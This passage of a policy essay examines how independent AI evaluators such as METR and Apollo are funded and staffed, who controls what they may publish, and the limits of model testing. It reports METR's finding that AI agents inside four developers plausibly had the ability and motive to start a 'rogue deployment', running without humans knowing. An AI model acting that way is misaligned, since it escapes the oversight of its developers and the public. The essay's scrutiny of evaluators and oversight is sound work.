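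A ban on hiring from the developers would make it harder for evaluators to recruit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports Barnes as saying that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its new funding. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies. Requiring new staff to sell their shares, or keeping them away from assessments of former employers for a few years, would limit recruitment less.

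METR's ban on employees' donations will probably be hardest to apply when Anthropic's staff can give away more of their shares. METR accepts money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine gifts from many donors. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its managers then chose to fund METR, the donation would arguably not be "at the direction of" the employee. METR's website summary of the rule also mentions employees but not former employees who still own shares. METR could close both gaps by asking funds and donors where their money came from, though it would have to turn some away.

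### Who decides what evaluators may report

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still need its permission to see or publish the evidence. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR asked people not to say it had "audited" either model. METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model.

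METR had better terms by 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the company could decide which non-public evidence METR might publish but had no editorial control.

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that AI agents working inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without humans knowing. Any of the companies would have had good reason to soften this conclusion if it had controlled the text, so METR's editorial independence seems to have been real.

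The companies' right to withhold evidence caused more trouble in November, when Anthropic's redactions left readers unable to check METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. A partial remedy would be to let another outsider, such as a government institute, read the redacted material and say publicly whether it supported the study's conclusion.

#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

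CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists what the promises left undecided: who should pay the evaluators, how much access they should get and whom they should report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. METR's trouble with hiring suggests that money isn't its main problem, but smaller evaluators can't count on $71 million in donations. If they have to charge the developers, their independence will depend on rules like Apollo's.

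The accord also didn't settle which employees could talk to evaluators. This became a dispute within days, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them said they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. OpenAI's later terms for Apollo are clearer than what the three researchers had. But an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance could not have a substantive conversation with Apollo about OpenAI's managers without the company's knowledge.

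Disputes have therefore tested the rules about information much more than the rules about money. Anthropic and OpenAI each had something they wanted to protect, and each decided what outsiders could learn. METR's refusal of payment has so far faced only criticism. METR has not yet had to choose, at least in public, between a large gift and an awkward finding. The real test of Apollo's rules would come when a client decided whether to renew its contract after a harsh report.

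Evaluators could resist this pressure better if they could appeal to somebody other than the company. Under a voluntary accord, an evaluator who loses access can complain publicly, but the developer can find another evaluator. A law could require the developer to keep an evaluator until it finishes its work, or let a regulator choose the evaluator and collect the fee. Evaluators can already earn some money from public bodies instead of developers, as METR does through its technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

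Even complete independence would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that testing groups of interacting AI systems adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". An honest evaluator with full access could pass a model that later does something nobody had thought to test for. METR once asked that nobody call its work an audit, which is still a sensible precaution for evaluators whose names a developer might want to use in publicity.
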